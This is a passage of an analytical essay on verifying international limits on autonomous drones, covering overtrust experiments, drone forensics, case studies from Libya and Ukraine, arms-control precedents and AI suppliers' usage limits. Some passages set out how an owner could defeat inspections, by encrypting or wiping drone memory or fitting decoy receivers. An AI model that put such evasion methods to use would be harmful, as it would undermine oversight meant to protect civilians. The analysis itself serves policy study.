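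People did far worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for an enemy or for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

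When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67.3 percent in the second, with 423. After a disagreement, their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

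Much of the gap between 8 percent and 67 percent is probably due to the cadets being able to look at the aircraft again and compare its wings and tail with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory to check. An operator who sees only a score and a name is more like Holbrook's participants. This suggests that, for a treaty, what the console displays may matter more than whether somebody pressed the button. The glass-box record would at least preserve the display.

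Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A person who has seen the system get 500 targets right has little reason to study the next one closely. Overruling the machine does not prove good judgement either. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

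An auditor with thousands of records could look for patterns that a single record does not show. If an operator approved 400 suggestions in a row, at 15 seconds each, the software might have been excellent or the operator might have stopped looking, and the auditor could not tell which from the records alone. Requiring a minimum time for each approval would not help much, because operators could wait until it had passed. Airports have a better method for checking baggage screeners. They insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and count how many the screeners notice. An army could similarly plant false targets during exercises, with civilians clearly visible, and record how many its operators approved. The results would apply to those operators on a quiet day, and the operators might look more carefully if they knew that some of the targets were false.

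## What can be learned after an attack without the owner's help?

The records that Altmann proposes stay with the owner. An owner who has broken the rules may refuse to produce them, or may have kept the drone off the register. An investigator would then have to work with what sensors and witnesses recorded during the attack and with whatever fell to the ground.

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Zachary Kallenborn (2025), who studies drone warfare at King's College London, argues that the verification of autonomous weapons should concentrate on evidence available after an attack. Inspectors traditionally watch production and acquisition, he points out. That suits nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium takes rows of centrifuges that are hard to hide. But a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves.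 He therefore wants investigators to find out whether an army is using or has used a forbidden weapon in combat, so that other governments can impose sanctions or other penalties. He expects this to deter particularly flagrant violations, but not every violation.

Wrecks are plentiful because Russia and Ukraine lose so many drones. Armies also have their own reasons to take captured drones apart, such as learning how to jam them. *Sherlock Drone*, the *RUSI Journal* article by Kallenborn and Plichta on which the essay is based, presents drone forensics as a new method for national security, law enforcement and global security. A treaty could draw on that work. The evidence arrives late by Nitze's standard, because a wreck appears only after an attack, but a few early wrecks might give warning of a larger attack.

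### Watching the attack

Kallenborn suggests that suitable sensors could show a drone reacting faster than a person can. Most people take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer to recognise a vehicle and decide to attack it. If a truck drives out of a tunnel and a drone overhead dives at it a tenth of a second later, nobody decided to attack after seeing the truck come out, though an operator may have marked the truck before it entered the tunnel and ordered the drone to strike when it reappeared.

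A slow reaction proves even less, because a programmer can add a two-second pause with one line of code. The pause would make the weapon lose some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, but this would hardly matter if the target were a parked truck rather than an incoming missile.

The number of simultaneous attacks can also be a clue. Take an invented case in which drones carry out 60 separate engagements in 30 seconds. If a person needs 10 seconds for each decision, one operator can make three decisions in that time, so the attack needs:

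60 × 10 / 30 = 20 operators

If investigators know that the unit had only five operators, the attack looks suspicious. But this depends on the assumption that each decision took 10 seconds. At 2 seconds per decision, four operators would be enough. The calculation also uses the times when the drones struck, which may be well after people made the decisions. Five operators could have marked 60 parked vehicles in two minutes and then released all the drones together.

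Kallenborn mentions another innocent explanation, that the drones were following programmed satellite-navigation routes. He thinks seeing many drones adapt to events at the same time would be more informative. If the 60 vehicles scattered after the first explosion, and dozens of drones whose targets were already burning turned to new ones within a second or two, five operators could not have made those choices.

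Investigators can also check whether the drone was transmitting video. An operator who steers by the drone's camera needs that video, and receivers on the ground can pick up the radio signal that carries it. If there was no signal, probably nobody was watching, unless the video travelled through a fibre-optic cable. But a missing signal doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates may also send no video.

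An intercepted order would be better evidence, such as a recording of a commander telling a crew to cut the link and let the drones find their own targets. Even this could be ambiguous, because "let it find the target" might mean letting a drone home in on a truck the operator has already marked. The government that made the recording may prefer to keep it secret, because publishing it would reveal to the enemy which channels are insecure.

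Kallenborn would also consult laws, policies and public statements, and look for signs that an army has included autonomous weapons in its training and organisation. In his view, these can help show whether an accusation is plausible, but only to the extent that the state is open about them.

### Examining the wreck

If a recovered drone seems to have no way of receiving commands, Kallenborn considers this strong evidence that it operated autonomously. But a fibre-optic drone also needs no radio antenna, because a person steers it through a cable. The two are easy to confuse, and SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) uses a photograph of fibre-optic drones for a story about drones that nobody steered. An investigator would have to look for the cable's spool and connector, check for signs that the crash had torn off an antenna, and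 rule out that the drone had flown to coordinates a person entered before launch.

The absence of an AI chip is not always strong evidence that a weapon lacked autonomous capabilities. Kallenborn thinks it would be for a drone, though he does not regard the presence of a chip as conclusive. Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher, explains in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that the first version of the British Brimstone missile can find and kill tanks by itself within an area its operators assign. Brimstone searches with radar and entered service in 2005, years before anyone sold AI chips for small drones. The Israeli Harpy, which is older, circles until it detects a radar's signal and then dives on the source. A missing chip is better evidence against autonomy in a drone that has only a camera, though Mittelsteadt's point that an ordinary processor may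 be enough for a small drone still applies.

The drone's memory can reveal the most. Kallenborn lists flight logs, altitude data, images and video. A log might show that an operator marked a truck shortly before the attack, or that the drone switched to a search mode and received no further commands. Program code is weaker evidence than a log because it shows what the drone could do, not what it did on that flight. Drones that home in on a target chosen by an operator also carry recognition software, so a list of object types in the code does not by itself show that the drone chose its target.

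Reading the memory of a military drone is difficult. Investigators may have reference copies of the software and know the components of common commercial drones, but not of military ones. *Drone Forensics*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, compares the state of drone forensics to that of mobile phone forensics ten years earlier. The data is also hard to trust, because the people who recover a drone are usually its owner's enemies and could alter its memory. Copying the memory in front of neutral witnesses and publishing a hash of the copy would expose any changes made afterwards, but not those made before.

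### How much a clue is worth

Since every clue has more than one explanation, an investigator needs a way to weigh them. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives one:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the clue if autonomous ÷ chance of the clue if a person ordered the attack)

Suppose, in a second invented case, that an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an attack was autonomous, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then finds a clue that is 20 times more likely to appear if the attack was autonomous than if a person ordered it. The odds become 20 to 9, and the probability rises to 20/29, or about 69 percent. This would justify a closer look but would hardly justify sanctions, since a person would have ordered the attack in nearly a third of such cases.

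| Suspicion before the clue | After a clue twice as likely under autonomy | After a clue 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 17 percent |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 69 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent | 95 percent |

The strength of a clue can change during a war. Suppose that 80 percent of an army's autonomous drones have no radio antenna, compared with 4 percent of its piloted ones. An autonomous drone is then 20 times as likely as a piloted one to lack an antenna. If the army buys piloted fibre-optic drones until 40 percent of its piloted drones lack an antenna, an autonomous drone is only twice as likely to lack one. Finding no antenna would then raise a 10 percent probability that the drone was autonomous to only about 18 percent.

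Two independent clues of strength 20 would raise the suspicion from 10 percent to about 98 percent. But clues often depend on each other. A drone without an antenna cannot transmit, so an investigator who counts its missing antenna and its radio silence as two separate clues will be far too confident.

### Libya, 2020

In 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back those of General Khalifa Haftar. The United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers (United Nations, 2021). The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that circles before it attacks. According to the panel, the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

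The panel did not write that this was the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone, though many people took it that way. The "or" in its account leaves open whether a piloted aircraft or a Kargu-2 hit any particular convoy. The sentence about programming describes what the drones were set up to do and does not identify any attack made without a link. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says the panel implied that soldiers had probably died, but Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say so for certain.

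The wreck of a Kargu-2 would not have shown which mode the crew used, because operators can use the drone either manually or autonomously (KPBS, 2021). The panel also had little reason to investigate the mode. Its job was to find violations of the embargo, and Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 was a violation in either case. The panel listed the transfer as a violation identified on 27 May 2020.

For its account of the fighting, the panel drew on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses, social media and its own work. It mentions no flight log, recovered code or intercepted order in that account. It complained that Turkey had not given detailed answers to its questions about arms supplies. Kallenborn reports that Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish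 platforms could have the technology. The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously at all, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Outsiders know of the supposed autonomy only by inference from the type of drone, perhaps supported by confidential testimony that they cannot check.

### Near Bakhmut, 2024

The Ukrainian case became known through an admission by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. In an interview published by *New Scientist* on 10 June 2026, he discussed a test that had taken place two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets.

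Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes a source as saying "There is no connection to the drone at all", so nobody could watch through the cameras or call off an attack. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and people concluded from what these drones showed that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

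The claim that the drones chose their own targets rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. He told *New Scientist* that his present company had taken no part but that he had first-hand information, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The separate claim that these drones killed the soldiers rests on the later flights. A camera can show bodies and a wrecked truck, but in a sector full of artillery and piloted drones it cannot easily show which weapon hit them.

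An admission usually deserves weight because it may harm the person who makes it, but Kokhanovskyy's may also help him. He said the project had stalled because of existing restrictions, and officials at the same press event said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax them. Arms makers also have reason to advertise what their products can do. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drone had carried out small autonomous attacks, but nobody had independently verified this when CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) appeared. Kokhanovskyy's account is specific and technically plausible, so it is probably true at least in outline. Some later writers have left out the uncertainty. In November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reported the deaths as fact in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

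An outside investigator would have had little evidence to work with. Ten pilots could have flown the ten drones, and any wrecks would have been near the Russian positions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones that work without a link may leave no operator logs or video. Ukraine's public doctrine reportedly forbids the use of AI in the final stage of attacks on soldiers. It is unclear whether that rule already applied in 2024, but an investigator who relied on it would have been less likely to suspect the army running the test.

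### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

Forensic work played the main part in only one of the three cases. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts and officials believe the drone was autonomous.

The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the wrecks, investigators found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course, and code for the types of object it was to recognise and attack. An operator had apparently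 programmed the fatal drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick out a propane tank there by itself. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

These clues are stronger together than separately. Six pilots could easily have flown the six drones, and the missing antenna and the radio silence are nearly the same fact. The stored data are stronger evidence because they count against both of the main alternatives to autonomy. A person steering through a cable does not need terrain pictures to keep the drone on course, and a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need to recognise propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the research institute CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing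 civilians.

The evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wrecks of two similar drones, but the article does not mention them showing the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza says the computer whose memory could be read came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but The Insider refers to computers from other Russian drones, so it is unclear whether anyone read the fatal drone's memory. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was a Jetson Orin, which supports the Ukrainian account of the hardware but not of the software. Nvidia also said it could not trace where each unit went after resale.

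Even if both sides accepted all these facts, they could disagree about whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. Russia could argue that the propane tanks at one named petrol station were a "specific group of targets", which would put the drone outside the GGE's definition. Ukraine could answer that the operators specified only a place and a type of object, and that the software chose the tank. The attack also might not have broken a ban on targeting people, since the software was looking for propane tanks and the three people died because the drone missed.

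### What defeats the method

The Ukrainian investigators were lucky that some of the drones failed to explode, that their memory was readable, and that they came down in territory Ukraine controlled.

An owner can fit a weapon with a charge that destroys its computer, and an attack drone that works properly destroys itself anyway. But if one drone in 20 fails to explode, an army that launches 1,000 leaves about 50 largely intact. Self-destruction therefore hides evidence much better in a small test than in a long campaign.

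Encryption is cheaper and scales better. The drone needs the key to start its software, so a simple design stores the key on board, where a skilled laboratory might extract it. A careful owner would instead have a technician load the key into working memory just before launch, and it would disappear soon after the power failed. Investigators would then be unable to read the stored data in any of the 50 intact wrecks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when drones fly in jammed areas, nobody can verify afterwards what they saw or targeted. The Zaporizhzhia wrecks show that this claim is too broad for drones with readable memory, but it may become true if owners start encrypting. Even then, investigators could still see that a drone had a camera and a Jetson but no antenna.

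Access to the wreckage of a weapon depends on who controls the area where it fell. A retreating army leaves behind the sites where it was attacked, as Haftar's forces did in 2020, so the attacker, which may have broken the rules, can collect the remains of its own weapons. Near a static front, it's possible that neither side can reach them. Neutral investigators would need permission from whoever controls the area, and by the time they got it, soldiers might have moved or stripped the remains.

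Homing drones are the hardest problem because many of the proposed limits allow them, and their wreckage looks almost the same as that of drones that choose their own targets. Meduza notes that armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. craigssmith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, writes that Ukrainian drones of this kind run on cheap single-board computers, with Jetson modules when needed. So when an investigator finds a Jetson and recognition software in a wreck, the most likely explanation is often that a person ordered the attack and then lost the link to the drone.

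The best way to tell a homing drone from a searching munition would be a log of when the operator marked the target, or a stored picture of the particular truck the operator chose. A searching munition would have neither. But an owner could program its homing drones to erase both on impact. For a few dollars each, it could also fit its searching munitions with unused receivers, so that investigators could not use a missing antenna as a clue.

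## Who would do the checking, and what access would they need?

If an owner wipes its drones' memory, investigators will find little in a wreck. They would learn more if they could inspect weapons the owner still has, read its records or talk to the people who work with them. Five kinds of checker might get some of that access.

| Checker | Likely access | Independence | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
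| International treaty organisation | Declared bases, registered weapons and attack records | Answers to all the parties, including the suspect | Weapons and sites that nobody has declared |
| Other parties to the treaty | Short visits to declared units, places at exercises | Each team works for a government with its own interests | Software, and whatever happens between visits |
| National intelligence | Satellites, intercepted signals and informants, without anyone's permission | Serves one government, which may hide or slant the findings | Code on a server, small tests |
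| Non-governmental monitors | Public records, witnesses, wrecks, leaks | Free of government orders, but reliant on donors and often committed to a ban | Bases and secret programmes |
| Companies that supply AI | Possibly the customer's use of their models | The customer pays them | Software that an army writes or downloads itself |

Gubrud and Altmann would combine most of these, with a treaty organisation that has its own technical experts, a non-governmental body to fill the gaps, and national intelligence as a further resource. In 2013 they thought that inspections, safeguards such as the glass boxes, and investigations of suspicious incidents would be enough to verify a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people or non-strategic targets. For weapons of strategic concern, they thought states might need stronger measures. Altmann would have the organisation itself inspect bases and observe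 exercises, which he considers more suitable for an international treaty than having states inspect each other.

Iraq shows why independence matters as well as access. Before the 2003 invasion, the American government said, based on its intelligence, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors had made about 700 visits since November 2002 without finding any stockpiles, and the American-led search after the invasion found none either. Intelligence agencies can watch a country that refuses inspectors, but other governments have good reason to want an independent check on what those agencies report.

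Non-governmental monitors have done well with landmines. Gubrud and Altmann describe the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor as the de facto verification mechanism for the treaties on those weapons, although its researchers have no right to enter military bases. Their work is easier because minefields and injuries provide evidence for years. An autonomous attack leaves the same crater as a piloted one, so a similar monitor for autonomy would depend much more on leaks and wreckage.

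### What earlier inspectors counted

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep up to 20,000 tanks. Every year, each government told the others how many of each it had and which units held them. Foreign teams then visited a sample of the sites and counted. A team named the site only after arriving in the country, which gave the hosts little time to move anything.

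The declarations almost immediately exposed an attempt to get around the treaty. The Soviet Union had assigned three army divisions to coastal defence and argued that their equipment was exempt because the treaty did not cover naval forces. The United States held back ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to offset the equipment with cuts elsewhere. A government with searching munitions might similarly list them as reconnaissance drones, but a detailed declaration would at least give other governments a specific claim to challenge.

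Counting works when a rule limits the number of some recognisable object. The European inspectors had no right to enter a room if all its doors were two metres wide or less, but they missed no tanks as a result, because a tank would not fit through. A room like that could hold hundreds of small drones, and inspectors who were let in would still have to find out what software the drones carried.

For autonomy, the closest equivalent to counting tanks may be comparing the number of drones with the number of operators. If a unit has 500 drones and 20 control stations, each station would have to handle 25 drones for all of them to fly at once. That ratio would be suspicious for large reusable aircraft, but it may mean nothing for single-use drones, because 20 pilots who each fly five missions a day would use up 500 drones in five days.

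The Vienna Document, which covers the 57 states of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, deals more with military activity than with stocks of weapons. Governments must give 42 days' notice of exercises above certain sizes, such as 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and must invite observers to the larger ones. Each must accept up to three inspections a year of areas where another state suspects an unannounced exercise. A government that introduces a new type of major weapon must demonstrate it to the others within a year.

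A similar approach would partly work for limits on autonomy. Observers at a drone exercise could count the operators and see how many engagements they handled at once. An army could comply only while observed, but it would then have to practise large autonomous attacks elsewhere or go to war without practising them. A demonstration of a new weapon could show foreign officers how a person orders an attack, but not that the weapon always waits for the order.

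Mutual inspection also depends on goodwill, which tends to disappear when it is most needed. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the forces gathering near its border, and Russia did not answer. American intelligence and commercial satellites had already revealed the build-up, since tanks and field hospitals are visible from above. Satellite images would not show an update to a weapon's software.

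The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to the problem of autonomy, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Its parties declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored their destruction until the last declared stocks were gone in July 2023. The inspectors also visit a selection of civilian chemical plants, where they check records and sometimes take samples. They can use quantity as a clue, since a laboratory may need a few grams of nerve agent for research but has no peaceful use for a tonne. The size of a software file gives no such clue, because the same file can put a forbidden mode on one drone or on 10,000.

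Under the convention, any party can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the inspected party cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected party receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the border, and may then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site.

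A delay of four and a half days is tolerable for chemicals because traces of them stay in soil, concrete and pipes. It would be far too long for drones, because deleted code leaves no such residue and one technician, taking a minute per drone, could replace the software on 6,480 of them in 108 hours of work. A challenge inspection for autonomy would have to prevent changes to the weapons at once, for instance by letting inspectors seal a random selection on arrival.

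The convention also lets the host protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take a sample under these conditions, but inspectors at a drone base would need to examine the computers themselves.

In the convention's first 25 years, no party requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one and finds nothing embarrasses itself and may face a request in return. The right to request inspections may still deter some violations, but nobody has tested how well it works against a state determined to hide something.

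Voting rules have mattered too. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW team that identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The following year, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW that task by 82 votes to 24. A body that decides by consensus, as the CCW does, could not have done this.

### Why owners resist

Each of these regimes had to reveal enough to reassure a rival without helping it win a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this tradeoff the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to build certain weapons, yet such agreements are historically rare. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that the monitoring needed to prove compliance may also reveal how to attack the state that complies.

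A simplified version of the argument fits on one line:

agreement possible only if: least access that would convince the rival ≤ most access that the owner can safely give

If the rival needs to see more than the owner can show, the two will not agree to limits, even if both would keep their promises. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over two centuries.

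Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An inspector from a neutral country would lessen this worry but not remove it, because her government or organisation might be hacked. Scharre and Lamberth note the same trade-off and add that states do not always need a formal inspection system, since national intelligence can sometimes provide enough transparency. They think a formal system may be necessary for weapons that states can develop in secret. Hidden software seems to fit that description.

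The mechanisms in Mittelsteadt's study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, differ a good deal in what they would reveal. For comparison, the last row shows the full access his scheme is meant to avoid.

| What the inspector may do | What she learns | What the owner may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Look for AI chips | Whether the weapon can run demanding AI software quickly | The type of hardware |
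| Read the code in a "verification zone" | Where the signal to fire comes from | How the firing system works, and perhaps how to interfere with it |
| Hash that code again on later visits | Whether it has changed | Almost nothing |
| Receive hashes from a device on the weapon | Whether the code changes between visits | When updates happen and, if the device uses radio, where the weapon is |
| Monitor the processor's faint radio emissions | Whether it is running unexpected code | Possibly when the computer is busy |
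| Read all the code | What the present version contains | How to jam, decoy or hack the weapon |

The hash in the third row is useful only after somebody has done the work in the second row. Mittelsteadt recommends that governments agree in advance which parts of a weapon to open to inspection, label those parts in a standard way and keep secret technology out of them.

He answers the objection that this would mean redesigning weapons by saying that arms control has required long and costly changes before. In 2021, the United States was still working through the changes required by the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than two decades after it took effect. The comparison is useful for thinking about time and expense, but less useful for judging whether the changes would last, because the owner of a redesigned drone could alter it again, whereas a destroyed shell can't be restored.

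### A device that answers one question

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and displays only the answer to a question both sides have agreed on. It lets the owner give more access without revealing more information.

Britain and Norway developed one for nuclear disarmament in a project that began in 2007. Suppose a state promises to dismantle a warhead and presents a closed container to inspectors, who want to confirm that it holds plutonium suitable for weapons. A detector can check this by measuring the energies of the gamma rays the plutonium gives off, which reveal its mixture of isotopes. But the full measurement might also reveal something about the warhead's design, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others to build a bomb.

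The British and Norwegian engineers put electronics between the detector and the inspector to check whether plutonium was present and whether the ratio of two isotopes was below an agreed limit. The inspector saw only a green light for yes or a red light for no. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state and Britain played the inspecting state without nuclear weapons, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

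The owner and the inspector both have to trust the box. The owner worries that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green. It helps if they design it together from simple parts. They can also build several copies and let the inspector choose one at random to use for the measurement and others to take home and dismantle. If the owner has rigged one copy in ten, the inspector has only a 10 percent chance of using it for the measurement, and if all ten are rigged, she will find out as soon as she examines a spare.

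The OPCW uses a similar method to analyse chemical samples. Its instruments can run in a mode that compares a sample with a list of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so that a company's other products stay secret.

The hard part of inspecting a drone is choosing what question the inspection should answer. The main question is whether the drone can attack without an order, but no detector can measure that. Inspectors can check a nuclear warhead by detecting gamma rays from its plutonium, because the warhead cannot work as designed without the plutonium. But a military could remove the search software from a munition before an inspection and reinstall it the same day.

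A better question is whether the approved firing routine is installed. A device could read the drone's memory, compute the hash and show a green light if it matched the approved version's. The inspector would learn nothing about the recognition software, but the result would be valid only until the next update and wouldn't rule out a second computer hidden elsewhere in the drone.

Inspectors could also test how the drone's software behaves without seeing its code. They might load 500 secret test scenes into a sealed box, and the owner would load the software. The box would report only whether the software ever tried to fire without an order, and the owner would not learn the scenes. The test would miss an autonomous firing mode that stayed off until it received a secret signal. The answers could also reveal the drone's weaknesses. Each yes or no can halve the possibilities, so 20 well-chosen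 tests could single out one among about a million. An inspector who kept changing the camouflage on a test vehicle could gradually learn what the drone fails to recognise, so the treaty would have to limit the number of tests.

The most promising use of an information barrier is to check whether an operator's order came before a past launch. The glass boxes proposed for attack records would store the times of both. The barrier could compare them and show only green or red, so the treaty organisation would not learn how many attacks each unit made or at what hours. This check would still have the weaknesses of the records, including staged operators, but it would remove one of the owner's reasons to refuse.

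Cryptography may eventually do some of this without a box. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang et al., 2022) presents such proofs for a neural network that classifies full-size photographs. In principle, an owner could use one to show that an approved network had labelled a particular image "truck", while keeping the network's weights secret. Making the proof takes far more computing than running the network, so the owner would make it after the attack. The proof would not show that the image came from the drone's camera.

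### Watching development and testing

All these methods start with the owner presenting a weapon for inspection. If large trials are as hard to hide as Gubrud and Altmann expected, outsiders could notice a forbidden weapon before that. Gubrud and Altmann would also require states to declare any existing programmes that the treaty obliged them to end.

A missile launch produces heat that satellites can detect, and the missile sends measurements back to its engineers by radio. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to send most of these measurements unencrypted and to exchange recordings after each test, so each side could follow what the other was developing. A treaty on autonomy could similarly require notices and recordings for tests of large armed drones, which need runways, large test ranges and months of flying.

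Small drones need much less. By the earlier calculation, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 flights without an error. Ten quadcopters, each flying ten times a day, would complete them in a month, on a farm or inside a large hangar. The sharpest commercial satellite images show about 30 centimetres per pixel, so a small quadcopter would appear as one or two pixels. The reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut did not become public for two years.

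Simulation reduces the number of visible flights further, and engineers can take much of the software from civilian products. Drones that film cyclists already follow a moving person, and farmers use aerial image recognition to count livestock. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian versions are difficult to tell apart and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Autonomy for small drones meets both conditions, so inspectors would need to look in more places, and each place would hold more unrelated secrets.

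Even a large programme can stay hidden if it has a civilian cover. After joining the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to work on them, many in supposedly civilian institutes. Western agencies had suspicions but learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Insiders could report violations that inspectors cannot detect, but most technical proposals leave them out. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that oblige soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. An engineer who removed the confirmation step from 10,000 drones would know about the change even if no inspector could find it. But the duty to report would be less effective in countries that lack independent courts or imprison people for reporting military secrets.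 A small project would also have few insiders who could report it.

Newer research on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns AI work on a much larger scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six approaches for overseeing work that uses thousands of advanced chips. Some rely on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others on people, including whistleblowers. According to the paper, many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Chip monitoring would miss a network that recognises trucks, because engineers can train one on a single workstation. It might work better for the large general-purpose models that could plan attacks and assign drones to targets, because these need data centres.

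### The companies that supply the models

Only a few companies make the most capable of those models, and some have tried to set their own limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the US defence department announced contracts in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The department later asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

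Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Department of War on reliability, but the department had not accepted. He also acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

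The government thought the restriction itself violated this principle. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Defense Department, "not a tech company". On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for threats such as foreign sabotage. The Defense Department also cancelled the company's contract.

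OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that same day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and that it can "independently verify" compliance. The department reaches the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI also runs the safety software around the models, including classifiers that can flag forbidden uses. The company can end the contract if the department breaks it. The statement appeared a day after the agreement, so it describes how OpenAI plans to check compliance but reports no results.

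OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only service does not provide. This argument is persuasive for a drone that must keep finding targets after its link fails, but it does not cover a model in a data centre that picks targets and sends drones to them while the links work. CSIS would count this arrangement as an autonomous weapon, and OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract to address it.

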